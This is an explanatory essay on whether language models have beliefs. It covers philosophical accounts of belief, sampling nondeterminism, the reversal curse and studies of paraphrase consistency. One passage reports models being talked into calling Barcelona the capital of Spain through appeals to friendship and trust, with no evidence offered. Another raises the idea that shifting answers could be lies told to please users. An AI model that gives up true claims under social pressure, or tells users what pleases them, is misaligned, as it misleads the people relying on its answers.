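# Inconsistent answers and whether language models have beliefs

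## What is it to believe, and why does inconsistency matter?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts and produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models further trained to hold conversations. Users and scientists who study these chatbots often say that a chatbot "thinks" a deadline is Friday or "knows" the capital of France. A statement that a system believes, thinks or knows something is called a belief ascription. Philosophers disagree about whether belief ascriptions to language models are ever literally true.

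Much of the doubt about whether language models have beliefs comes from their inconsistent answers. A model may affirm a claim in one wording and reject it in another. It may accept both a sentence and its negation, or learn that A is B and then fail to answer "A" when asked what B is. The argument from inconsistency concludes from such findings that the models have no beliefs. Whether it succeeds depends partly on what belief is and partly on what caused the conflicting answers, because the process that generates a model's text can produce different answers for reasons unrelated to the subject of the question.

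### How a model produces an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how training sets the weights. During pretraining, an algorithm has the network predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in passages from a body of text that often runs to trillions of words, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it again on sample conversations and on human rankings of its responses. After that the weights stay fixed, and a user who types a question changes only the prompt, which is the text the model responds to.

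Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how a language model produces text. The model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers. Each layer revises every list using the tokens before it, so the list for "sat" in "The cat sat on the" comes to include information about the cat. These temporary values are called activations. The model uses the final list to compute probabilities for the next token. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. Many recent models first generate text in which they work on the question, called thinking, and the answer depends on that text too. An instance is a model together with the text of one conversation. Two instances of the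 same model share all their weights but can still give opposite answers.

Even identical prompts can get different answers, because the software usually picks each token by sampling, or choosing at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, two runs of the same question will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

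Setting the temperature to 0 ought to make a model's output repeatable, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 2025 version of the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and getting 80 different completions. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", which do not conflict, since Queens is part of New York City. The completions differed because the number of requests a server handles at once affects the order in which it adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a change in order can slightly change the result, and that can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all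 1,000 completions were the same. Anyone who argues from differing outputs has to check that they conflict and that the conflict is more than an accident of this sort.

### Three accounts of belief

On the dispositional account, to believe a claim is to be disposed to speak, infer and act in the ways typical of someone who believes it. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief tends to say so when asked, to look in the fridge when she wants a beer, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if she opens the fridge and there is none. The list is open-ended, and no single disposition on it is necessary or sufficient for the belief. She has the belief if she fits the pattern well enough, and the same is true of traits such as being hot-tempered.

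A person can also have an excuse for departing from the pattern. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, tells a thirsty guest that he has none. His denial does not count against his believing that he has beer, because he departs from the pattern only in a narrow range of circumstances and would behave like any other believer once the guest left. If Joe had understood the question and had no such motive, his denial would lead us to expect him to depart from the rest of the pattern too.

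Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies that he does. When he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his denials, and in certain moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. A middling degree of belief, such as 0.6, does not describe her, because she can be quite confident each time. Schwitzgebel holds that she is in between believing and not believing. He thinks that once someone has described what she is disposed to do and feel in different situations, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

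Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain and predict its behavior as roughly rational. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. An interpreter assigns beliefs and desires together, to fit the whole of someone's conduct. In Geraldine's case, the interpreter looks for what best explains both the lunches and the late nights. Perhaps she believes that her son smokes but badly wants not to dwell on it. If no combination of beliefs and desires predicts what she will do, an interpretationist can conclude that she has no definite belief about whether he smokes, though she has plenty on other subjects.

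Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the instance playing chess wants to win and the instance writing poetry does not care. The second is that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the shifting answers, which would then be evidence of lying. For the second reply to be testable, the supposed goal has to predict which user will get which answer. Otherwise an interpreter could attribute any clash between answers to insincerity, and no evidence could count against the claim that the model has beliefs.

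For representationalists, a belief is an internal state that has content and plays a certain causal role. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend this view against Schwitzgebel in *Against dispositionalism*. They distinguish whether a mind stores a representation from which of its processes can access it, and access comes in degrees. For example, a person who cannot recall a name may still recognize it. They also argue that minds keep beliefs in separate stores (fragmented belief), which allows contradictory beliefs to coexist. On this view, Geraldine can believe both that her son smokes and that he does not, and the situation determines which belief guides her.

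So a representationalist cannot tell from conflicting answers alone whether a system has beliefs. Researchers have to find out what the system stores and what the stored state does. Goldstein and Levinstein expect this to be easier with language models than the interpretationist's task, because researchers can inspect everything inside the models. But they warn that a state may fail the causal half of the definition if it does not steadily guide behavior from one prompt to the next, however clear its content.

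### How much coherence does belief require?

Donald Davidson and David Lewis, two American philosophers close to interpretationism, connected belief with rationality even more closely. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) cites them for the view that to have a mind is to be interpretable against a backdrop of rationality and truth. On this view, having any beliefs requires some coherence, the fit among beliefs that logic and probability demand.

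On this view, an interpreter identifies each belief by its relations to others. Suppose a woman says that the bridge is closed, that cars are driving over it as usual, and that closed bridges carry no traffic. A listener will soon wonder whether she means what other people mean by "closed". An interpreter can recognize one contradiction when most of what a person says makes sense. But if contradictions are everywhere, nothing determines which beliefs contradict each other, and the interpreter no longer has a reason to attribute beliefs to the person.

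Perfect coherence is too much to ask of anyone. A truth table for n independent claims has 2ⁿ rows, so using one to check a hundred beliefs for consistency would mean going through about 10³⁰ rows. Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) proposes a weaker requirement that finite creatures can meet: a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that are appropriate given its beliefs and desires, and must sometimes remove an inconsistency when one arises. A person who accepts two incompatible claims meets this requirement if she tends to give one up when she considers them together. A system would fail it if it drew no consequences from anything it asserted and never resolved an inconsistency.

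On the usual view, knowing a claim requires more than believing it. The claim must be true, and the believer must hold it on good grounds or through a reliable process. Since Edmund Gettier's counterexamples of 1963, most philosophers have added that the believer must not be right merely by luck. A model might therefore believe a claim without knowing it if it would have answered incorrectly had the question been worded slightly differently. If knowledge entails belief, as most philosophers suppose, a successful argument that models believe nothing would also show that they know nothing.

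### The conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel's own account counts feelings such as surprise among the dispositions that make up a belief, which ties every question about model belief to the question whether models are conscious. To get around this, Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, introduces "belief*", with an asterisk, for belief without any commitment to consciousness. His conditions for a language model to believe* a claim P come down to four:

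1. **Consistent answers.** Asked directly about P, the model consistently outputs P or text to the same effect.
2. **Use in inference.** The model frequently outputs P where P bears on something else it is writing. Where P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to the text, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to output later.
3. **Rare denial.** The model rarely outputs the negation of P, a profession of ignorance about P, or the negation of something that plainly follows from P.
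4. **Stability.** These dispositions are relatively stable unless new evidence against P comes up.

"Consistently" and "rarely" are deliberately loose, since people are not perfectly consistent either. A model can also meet some of the conditions but not others. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed manganese as number 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. It made some use of what it had encoded, since it produced the right claim after writing out the sequence, but it had denied that claim a few lines earlier. Schwitzgebel declined to ascribe even belief* in such cases, though he was more willing to ascribe it for common knowledge such as the capital of France.

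The stability condition allows a model to change its answer only when it gets evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressured models without offering any evidence about the disputed fact. In the October 2025 round, models including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner came to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, after the experimenters had established that user and model were friends and that friendship requires trust. In February 2026, some successor models held out longer and resisted moves that had worked before, though not completely. The experimenters chose each move in response to the model's last reply and stopped once it gave way, so their result shows that a conversation can make a model change its answer without evidence, but not how often ordinary conversations would.

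### The argument from inconsistency

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. A system that believes a claim gives matching answers to equivalent questions about it, unless something interferes.
2. Language models often give conflicting answers to equivalent questions.
3. In these cases nothing interferes that would be compatible with belief.
4. So in these cases the models do not believe the claims in question.
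5. The cases are so many and so varied that no coherent body of belief is left over.
6. So language models have no beliefs.

A reader can accept the first conclusion, step 4, for some obscure claim and still reject the second. Getting from the first to the second requires premise 5, which rests on the work of Davidson and Lewis. On their accounts, scattered failures leave a believer with gaps, but pervasive failures remove the background needed to ascribe beliefs at all. Premise 2 has to be tested by experiment, and whether it is true can change with each new generation of models.

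Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a similar but more cautious argument, which they call the robustness strategy. If a model has some cognitive capacity, it should do well across all the tasks for which that capacity suffices. If it fails at one of them, we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes. They compare this to a student who does very well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The student may have cheated, or the tutor may have reused old questions. They point out that this kind of inference holds only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the capacity. In the numbered version, premise 3 has to rule out such explanations, and the argument depends mostly on that premise.

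They also raise a difficulty that affects premise 1. A theorist may define belief so narrowly that it requires discomfort at contrary evidence, or so broadly that a chess computer has beliefs. The more features of human belief the definition requires, the easier it is to show that a model falls short, and the less we learn from showing it.

The usual challenge to premise 3 relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system has internally, such as knowledge of grammatical rules, and performance is what it displays on a particular occasion. Tired or distracted speakers make grammatical mistakes even though they know the rules. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of counting the r's in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong. A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". If so, it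 has no direct access to the letters, and its error is more like misperceiving the word than being unable to count.

Millière and Buckner stress that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, and can also succeed without that ability because the question, or something close to it, appeared in its training text. So when a model gives two conflicting answers, the correct one may be the accident. Claiming that a model is competent also means little if any failure can count as interference. Schwitzgebel's treatment of Joe provides a check on such claims, which is that an interfering factor should explain failures within a limited range, and the answers should be consistent outside it.

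### Six explanations of one pair of answers

In an invented example, a model's training text included a page saying that the Ardle Bridge opened in 1894. One user asks, "Was the Ardle Bridge finished before 1900?" and the model answers yes. In a separate conversation, another user asks, "Was the Ardle Bridge still unfinished when 1900 began?" and the model again answers yes. There are at least six possible explanations for this contradiction.

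| Explanation | What happened in the case of the bridge |
|---|---|
| No belief | The model tends to answer "yes" to questions of this form, whatever bridge they concern. |
| A stored belief not recalled | The weights encode the date, but the second wording did not bring it up and the model guessed. |
| Separate beliefs tied to different cues | The model also absorbed newspaper complaints about endless building works, and each wording draws on a different body of information. |
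| Different speakers | Earlier text in the second conversation led the model to write as a character for whom the bridge is unfinished. |
| A different question understood | The model took "unfinished" to refer to a footpath that builders added in 1903. |
| Sampling noise | Both answers had a fair probability, and the draw went one way and then the other. |

Noise is the easiest explanation to test. A researcher can ask each question 100 times in fresh conversations. If the model puts the opening before 1900 in about 90 of 100 runs under either wording, its underlying state is fairly steady and the original conflict was an unlucky sample. An even split under both wordings would suggest that the model had no firm view. But if it answers "yes" 97 times to the first question and 95 times to the second, chance doesn't explain the conflict, and the wording is affecting the answers.

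The researcher can then ask both questions about other bridges, some much older and some much newer, and about names that belong to no bridge. If the model always answers "yes", its answers give no information about bridges, but it may still have the belief, since a habit of agreeing could hide it. The model can't answer an open question, such as "In which year did the Ardle Bridge open?", just by agreeing. If it gives a different year on every run, that supports the conclusion that it has no belief. If it reliably gives 1894, the date is encoded, and the failure on the second question begins to look like a failure of recall. Schwitzgebel similarly often cannot recall the surnames of college acquaintances, though he could confirm them if someone offered them. The open question has to leave out the year, because if "1894" is in the prompt, a correct answer may show only that the model can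 use the text in front of it.

To test for a misunderstanding, the researcher removes the ambiguity by asking, "On 1 January 1900, could carts cross the completed bridge?" If the model's answer changes here but not under other paraphrases that keep the word "unfinished", this suggests that the model misunderstood that word. Models sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one they were asked. Grzankowski and colleagues mention an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". When users rewrote the riddle so that the mother died instead, models still gave the stock answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

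If a model has two separate beliefs, each should affect its answers to related questions. A researcher can ask, in the vocabulary of the first question, whether a photograph from 1898 could show people walking across, and, in the vocabulary of the second, whether a ferry at the same spot still had customers in 1899. Each question needs a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may just try to be consistent with it. If the new answers reliably fit the original answer given in the same vocabulary, guessing is a poor explanation. A representationalist would look for two stored states, while a dispositionalist could call the same results an in-between case and consider the question settled. By Cherniak's standard, the important test is whether the model gives up one answer or keeps both when they appear in the same prompt.

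To test whether two conflicting answers come from different speakers, the researcher asks each question after the opening of the other conversation. If the answer depends on the opening and not on the question's wording, the two replies belong to two characters or, on Goldstein and Levinstein's first suggestion, two agents. The replies then conflict as two people's statements might, without either speaker contradicting itself.

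## Does a model know a fact it can recall in only one direction?

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Tom Cruise when researchers asked who her son was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in its title for failures like this, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot produce A when asked about B.

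The two answers about the Ardle Bridge contradicted each other, but a model that can't name someone's son contradicts itself only if it names the wrong person. Even without a contradiction, the failure counts against belief on Schwitzgebel's conditions. People rarely say they don't know something they believe, and the claim that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother plainly implies that Cruise is her son.

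### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund and colleagues used fictitious people to ensure that a model had seen each fact in only one order. They had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions, then paired them at random to make sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always had the name first and another thirty always had the description first, each in 30 wordings. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on these sentences and asked it about the fictitious people in new wordings.

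| Order in training | Correct when the question has the same order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0 percent is lower partly because a long description is harder to match word for word than a name.

The researchers also tested whether the model leaned even slightly toward the right answer, by comparing the probability it gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in 12 fine-tuning runs on four sizes of GPT-3. The training set included facts about other celebrities in both orders, to hint that such facts can be reversed, but this did not help.

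The test on real people was less controlled. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of child and parent. When given the parent, it could name the child in only 33 percent of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 had named the parent in every one of these pairs, so the 33 percent should be compared with 100 percent rather than 79. The researchers did not know what text GPT-4 had trained on, and its later privacy training might have made it withhold some names. But Llama-1 models without such training showed a gap in the same direction.

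These models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, but not when they had only learned it in training. When Berglund and colleagues prompted all four sizes of GPT-3 with three worked examples followed by a statement, the models reversed it between 97 and 100 percent of the time.

### Why learning "A is B" need not teach "B is A"

Suppose, for simplicity, that A and B are single tokens. Next-token training on the sentence "A is B" adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

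loss = −log P(A) − log P(is | A) − log P(B | A is)

The last term shrinks as the model gives B a higher probability after "A is". Answering the reverse question requires a high P(A | B is), which appears nowhere in the sum, so training can raise it only as a side effect. The term for P(A) only makes A more likely as the opening of a text.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked out why the side effect can fail to appear. In the simplest version of their model, every ordered pair of tokens has its own weight w, and the probability that B follows A is

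P(B | A) = exp(w(A→B)) / Σ exp(w(A→C)), summing over every token C.

With four tokens and every weight at 0, P(B | A) and P(A | B) are both 0.25. If training raises w(A→B) to 3, P(B | A) becomes e³/(e³ + 3), or about 0.87. But P(A | B) stays at 0.25 because it depends only on the weights that lead out of B, and training on A followed by B doesn't change them. The researchers proved a similar result for tokens represented by long random vectors, even when the training data gives every other fact in both orders.

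In a full-sized model the two directions share many weights, so they may not separate this cleanly. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether it will later be asked for A given B.

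Masked diffusion models, which are language models that learn by filling gaps, suffer less from the reversal curse. During training, such a model sometimes sees "[gap] is B" and has to recover A. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out that this alone does not explain how the model later completes "B is [gap]", where A comes after B. They show that in a one-layer masked diffusion model, the weights store how strongly B supports A regardless of the two words' positions. A separate part of the computation determines how much the model uses that support in a given position, so training on one pattern can carry over to the other. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses that still find reversal failures in models with access to words on both sides.

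### Sentences with no valid reverse

Making the training symmetrical would cause other problems, because many sentences should not be reversed. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "John is tall". A model trained on that sentence with a symmetrical loss might learn to write "tall is John".

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) raises a related objection to Berglund and colleagues' argument that "B is A" follows from "A is B" because identity is symmetrical. Identity is symmetrical in logic, but sentences in ordinary language are rarely reversible. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". There is therefore some reason for a model trained on ordinary language not to treat the two orders alike.

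*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the curse more carefully, using relations instead of the word "is". Under this definition, a model has the curse if it handles statements that a stands in relation R to b but has difficulty with the inverse relation from b to a. For example, the inverse of "Alice is Bob's mother" is "Bob is Alice's child". Even so, the reverse question may have several correct answers, so someone who knows that the Ardle Bridge opened in 1894 cannot be expected to answer "the Ardle Bridge" when asked what opened that year.

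So a reversal failure counts against a model only if the reverse question makes sense and the learned fact determines its answer. The questions about invented celebrities meet both conditions, since each description fits only one person. In the test on real parents, a parent could have several children, so the researchers asked for any child and repeated the question ten times.

### Three possible verdicts

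A model with the reversal curse may lack the fact and have learned only to continue certain strings of words. If so, it should fail whenever a question departs from those strings. It may instead have the fact but be unable to recall it when asked in one direction, in which case a hint or extra effort should bring out the answer without more training. Or it may have a one-way association from A to B and need another from B to A. Its success on the reverse question should then depend on whether training ever required it to produce A.

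The experiment with invented celebrities counts against two of these verdicts. When the description came first in both training and test, fine-tuned GPT-3 correctly answered 96.7 percent of questions in new wordings, so it had learned more than fixed strings. But if the fact had been present and merely hard to reach, the right name would probably have become slightly more likely in the reverse direction, and the researchers detected no increase.

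### Encoding and recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models newer than GPT-3, ranging from a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact was that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question includes the entity that came first in the source text, and the model must name the other ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"). A reverse question includes the later entity instead ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

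The study separates encoding a fact from knowing it. To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared and had it continue. In another version they replaced the last sentence of the passage with a direct question. They tested knowledge with four questions that came without the passage, two direct and two reverse. Each model answered every question eight times, and the grade g(q) for a question was the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. The definitions are:

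- A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **at least one** of the two encoding tasks.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **all four** knowledge questions.

The researchers counted a fact as encoded only if the model could answer without thinking, so that the model could not work out the answer from other facts. They measured knowledge both with and without thinking.

The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they did not know roughly a quarter to a third of them. With thinking, that share fell to 11 or 12 percent. Small models more often failed to encode the facts at all. The smallest Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 percent of them, compared with 23 percent for the version with 27 billion weights.

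Some of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because a model needs only one success to encode a fact but must pass every question to know it. A model that passed each of four questions for 93 percent of facts, with independent failures, would know only about 75 percent of the facts (0.93⁴). But the definitions cannot explain the gap between directions, because the researchers applied the same standard to both. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent on direct questions and 74 percent on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

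That gap disappeared on multiple-choice questions with four options. Nine of the models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Thinking also nearly closed the gap on open questions. It raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and by 19 on reverse ones, which cut the difference from 9 points to 2.

From this, Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, and that the models do have the association in both directions. They compare this failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a thinking-optimized model had encoded but did not know, and at most 20 percent of the facts it had not encoded, which supports their conclusion. If thinking mainly produced good guesses, it should have helped more with facts the model had not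 encoded.

Other work on thinking supports this. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that thinking lets models recall single facts that they could otherwise hardly ever produce, even though recalling them takes no reasoning. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models do not do their best thinking on such questions by default, and further training can improve it. An instruction to "think step by step" contains no information about Oasis, so if it improves an answer, the information must come from the weights.

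These results are good evidence that GPT-5 has often stored the facts it gets wrong on reverse questions, but weaker evidence that it has stored them in both directions. The encoding test runs forward, from the passage about Oasis to the name of the club, so passing it shows only that the model can get from the band to the club. A large model's training text is also likely to contain many well-known facts in both orders, so the 74 percent figure does not measure what a model can do with a fact it saw in only one order.

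### Recognizing an answer by working forward

A multiple-choice question also changes the task. If the options are four bands, the prompt includes the name "Oasis", and the model can recall the Boardwalk club from the band, the same direction as in training. It could pick the right answer without any association from the club to the band.

An earlier experiment suggests that models do work like this. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six small chat models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families on the invented celebrities. After training with the name first, the models scored below 4 percent on open questions that gave a description and asked for the name. When given four names to choose from, they picked the right one 65 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

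Models trained with the description first scored 85 to 94 percent when they had to produce the name from the description, but only 22 to 31 percent, about chance, when they had to choose the name from four options. This is surprising because a person who can give an answer unprompted can normally pick it from a list. Lin and colleagues attribute the result to a tendency to start from names. When they had the models write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of those facts began with a name. In one case, the model took a wrong name from the options and wrote that this person had composed the symphony in the question. Starting from a name worked only when the training text had put names before descriptions.

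So success in multiple choice shows that the model has some usable information connecting A and B, but not that it can go from B to A. Thinking may help in a similar way. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk could list bands from Manchester and check each against what it recalls about their first gigs. Gekhman and colleagues found that the facts a model writes down while thinking can help it retrieve the answer, and that invented facts make a wrong final answer more likely. This is consistent with the model searching through other facts to reach the answer, but it does not show that models usually answer reverse questions by listing candidates.

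### Is the problem meaning or order?

A model trained on "A is the father of B" might fail to infer "B is the son of A" because it has not learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small models from scratch on invented families. The training text included both statements for most families, but only the first for the test families.

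The models could then answer "Who is the son of A?" with B, reaching accuracies above 95 percent under the best training conditions. They had to infer that B was A's son, since the text about that family did not state it. But the question names A and the answer is B, so the order matches the training sentence. The models did far worse on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the relation stated in the text but reverses the order. They had the same trouble with symmetrical relations such as friendship, which have no inverse word to learn.

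When the researchers trained the models on facts about jobs in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), the gap almost vanished. This suggests that the gap in these models came from word order in the training sentences, not from a failure to understand family relations. The models were small and all the sentences came from templates. The researchers did not test whether the same explanation holds for large models trained on ordinary text.

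### What training that repairs reversal leaves behind

If training can fix the reversal curse, studying the fixed model might show whether it has one fact that serves both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of training that hide words and have the model restore them. They used BERT-Large, an older model built to fill gaps, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, which predicts the next token but here was given each sentence with gaps before the full version. They also trained small models from scratch.

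On the invented celebrities, ordinary training left accuracy on reverse questions near 0, while gap-filling raised it to 86.4 percent in BERT and 45.0 percent in Gemma. The researchers then repeated the gap-filling training without ever hiding the source entity, the A in "A is B". The models still had to restore other words, but never A. Accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0 percent on all three datasets where the researchers could run this test. Access to words on both sides was therefore not enough for these models to answer reverse questions, and they also had to be trained to predict A.

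Coda-Forno and colleagues next looked for a shared record of the fact in the model's activations. If one record served both directions, the activations when the model fills in B after A should resemble those when it fills in A after B more than they resemble the activations for unrelated facts. They did not find this resemblance. They also trained a probe, a small classifier, to detect whether a step from one fact to another led to the first fact's reverse or to some other fact. In Gemma the probe could not distinguish the reverse from an unrelated fact, and in BERT it could not distinguish the reverse from another fact about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the repaired models behave as if they store two separate entries.

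The experiment with hidden words supports that conclusion better than the activations do. The researchers measured the activations just before the model answered, and the two answers are different words, so the activations could differ even if both answers came from the same record. The probe also tested only for linear patterns, so it could have missed a more complicated connection between the two directions.

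Separate entries may result from how a model represents people and things. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that a model represents an entity one way when reading its name and another when about to produce it, and fails to connect the two. To test this, they trained ordinary transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on facts in which every entity was a single unit with no name to spell out. These models learned to reverse facts they had seen in one direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. So the proof that simplified models cannot reverse facts does not apply to every network trained by predicting the next item.

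Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, came closer to getting a model to reverse a fact it had learned in one direction. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented marriages. When trained only on statements like "Alice's husband is Bob", the model scored about 0 percent when asked who Bob's wife is. They then added lines that were true by definition, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", and accuracy rose to about 50 percent. The added lines don't give the model any new information about who married whom. They help because the model learns something about the phrase "Alice's husband" that it can apply to Bob, since it has learned the same name for both.

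The method is fragile. It failed when the researchers used the plainer line "The name of Alice is Alice", and some models learned to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy approached 100 percent with one-token names but was about 10 percent with three-token names.

Still, none of the training lines required the model to get from Bob to Alice, and whenever the model had to produce Alice's name, the name was already in the prompt. The 0 percent that Coda-Forno and colleagues found is therefore a result about the kinds of training they compared and doesn't hold for all models. Under the right conditions, a model can build the reverse association from the forward one.

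### One fact or two associations?

When a model has seen a fact in only one order, the evidence favors a one-way association. Training on that order does not raise the probability of the right name in the other direction, training on both orders removes the gap, and most fixes work by making the missing entity something the model has to predict. Most of GPT-5's errors on facts from Wikipedia are better described as failures of recall, because the model can often answer correctly when it is given a few options or allowed to think, with no change to its weights. The claim that the model lacks the fact fits well only for small models, which fail even when the original passage is in the prompt.

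These verdicts can be hard to distinguish. A telephone directory sorted by name makes it easy to find a person's number. Someone who has only the number can still find the name, but only by reading through every page. A model that finds a band by generating candidates and checking each one may be in the same position. Its answers would be the same whether we describe it as having one fact with poor access or a one-way association with a slow way around it.

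The difference matters to representationalists because they identify beliefs by what a system stores. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between storage and access, a state that links Oasis to the Boardwalk club could be a belief even if a question about the club doesn't activate it. Two separate entries would be two beliefs with equivalent contents, and a model could have one without the other. A dispositionalist can assess how much of the pattern of dispositions a model has without settling how the fact is stored. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the invented celebrities had a small part of that pattern, while GPT-5 with thinking has nearly all of the part these tests measure.

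A reversal failure alone doesn't establish in either case that the model doesn't believe the fact. The failures are limited to open questions that give B and ask for A, and the model often answers other questions well. Schwitzgebel's treatment of Joe suggests looking for this kind of regularity when deciding whether a failure can be excused. The excuse is less convincing for the invented celebrities, because nothing seems to have blocked the reverse answer and the association was probably never there.

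But encoding a fact isn't enough for belief either. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the example of a dictionary, which contains information about the world but doesn't know or believe anything. If a model can complete a Wikipedia passage about Oasis but can't use the information in any other way, we have little more reason to ascribe a belief to it than to the dictionary. The case for belief is stronger if the model also uses the fact when the prompt doesn't quote the passage, for instance by rejecting a story that puts the band's first gig in London.

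## Does a model believe an answer that changes with the wording?

Schwitzgebel's first condition for belief* is that a model consistently gives the same answer to a direct question, but a direct question can be worded in many ways. A model might answer 1894 to "In which year did the Ardle Bridge open?" and 1904 to "The Ardle Bridge opened in what year?" Both questions name the bridge and ask for the year, so the reversal curse can't explain the difference.

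### Measuring consistency

Paraphrase consistency is the share of pairs of equivalent questions that get the same answer. Suppose a researcher asks about the bridge in ten wordings, and the model answers 1894 to seven of them and 1904 to the other three. Ten wordings make 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). The seven matching answers make 21 agreeing pairs and the three matching answers make 3, so

consistency = (21 + 3) / 45 = 24 / 45 ≈ 53%.

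The figure sounds close to chance, although the model gave the same answer to 70 percent of the questions.

When software samples a model's answers at random, some pairs of answers will differ even if the wording has no effect. A model that gives one of two answers 90 percent of the time will give different answers in 18 percent of cases when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If 20 percent of answer pairs differ when the question is reworded, the rewording accounts for only about 2 percentage points.

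For yes-or-no questions, the subtraction has a simple form. Let p and q be the probabilities of "yes" under two wordings:

- disagreement between the wordings = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- average disagreement between repeats of one wording = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)
- difference = (p − q)²

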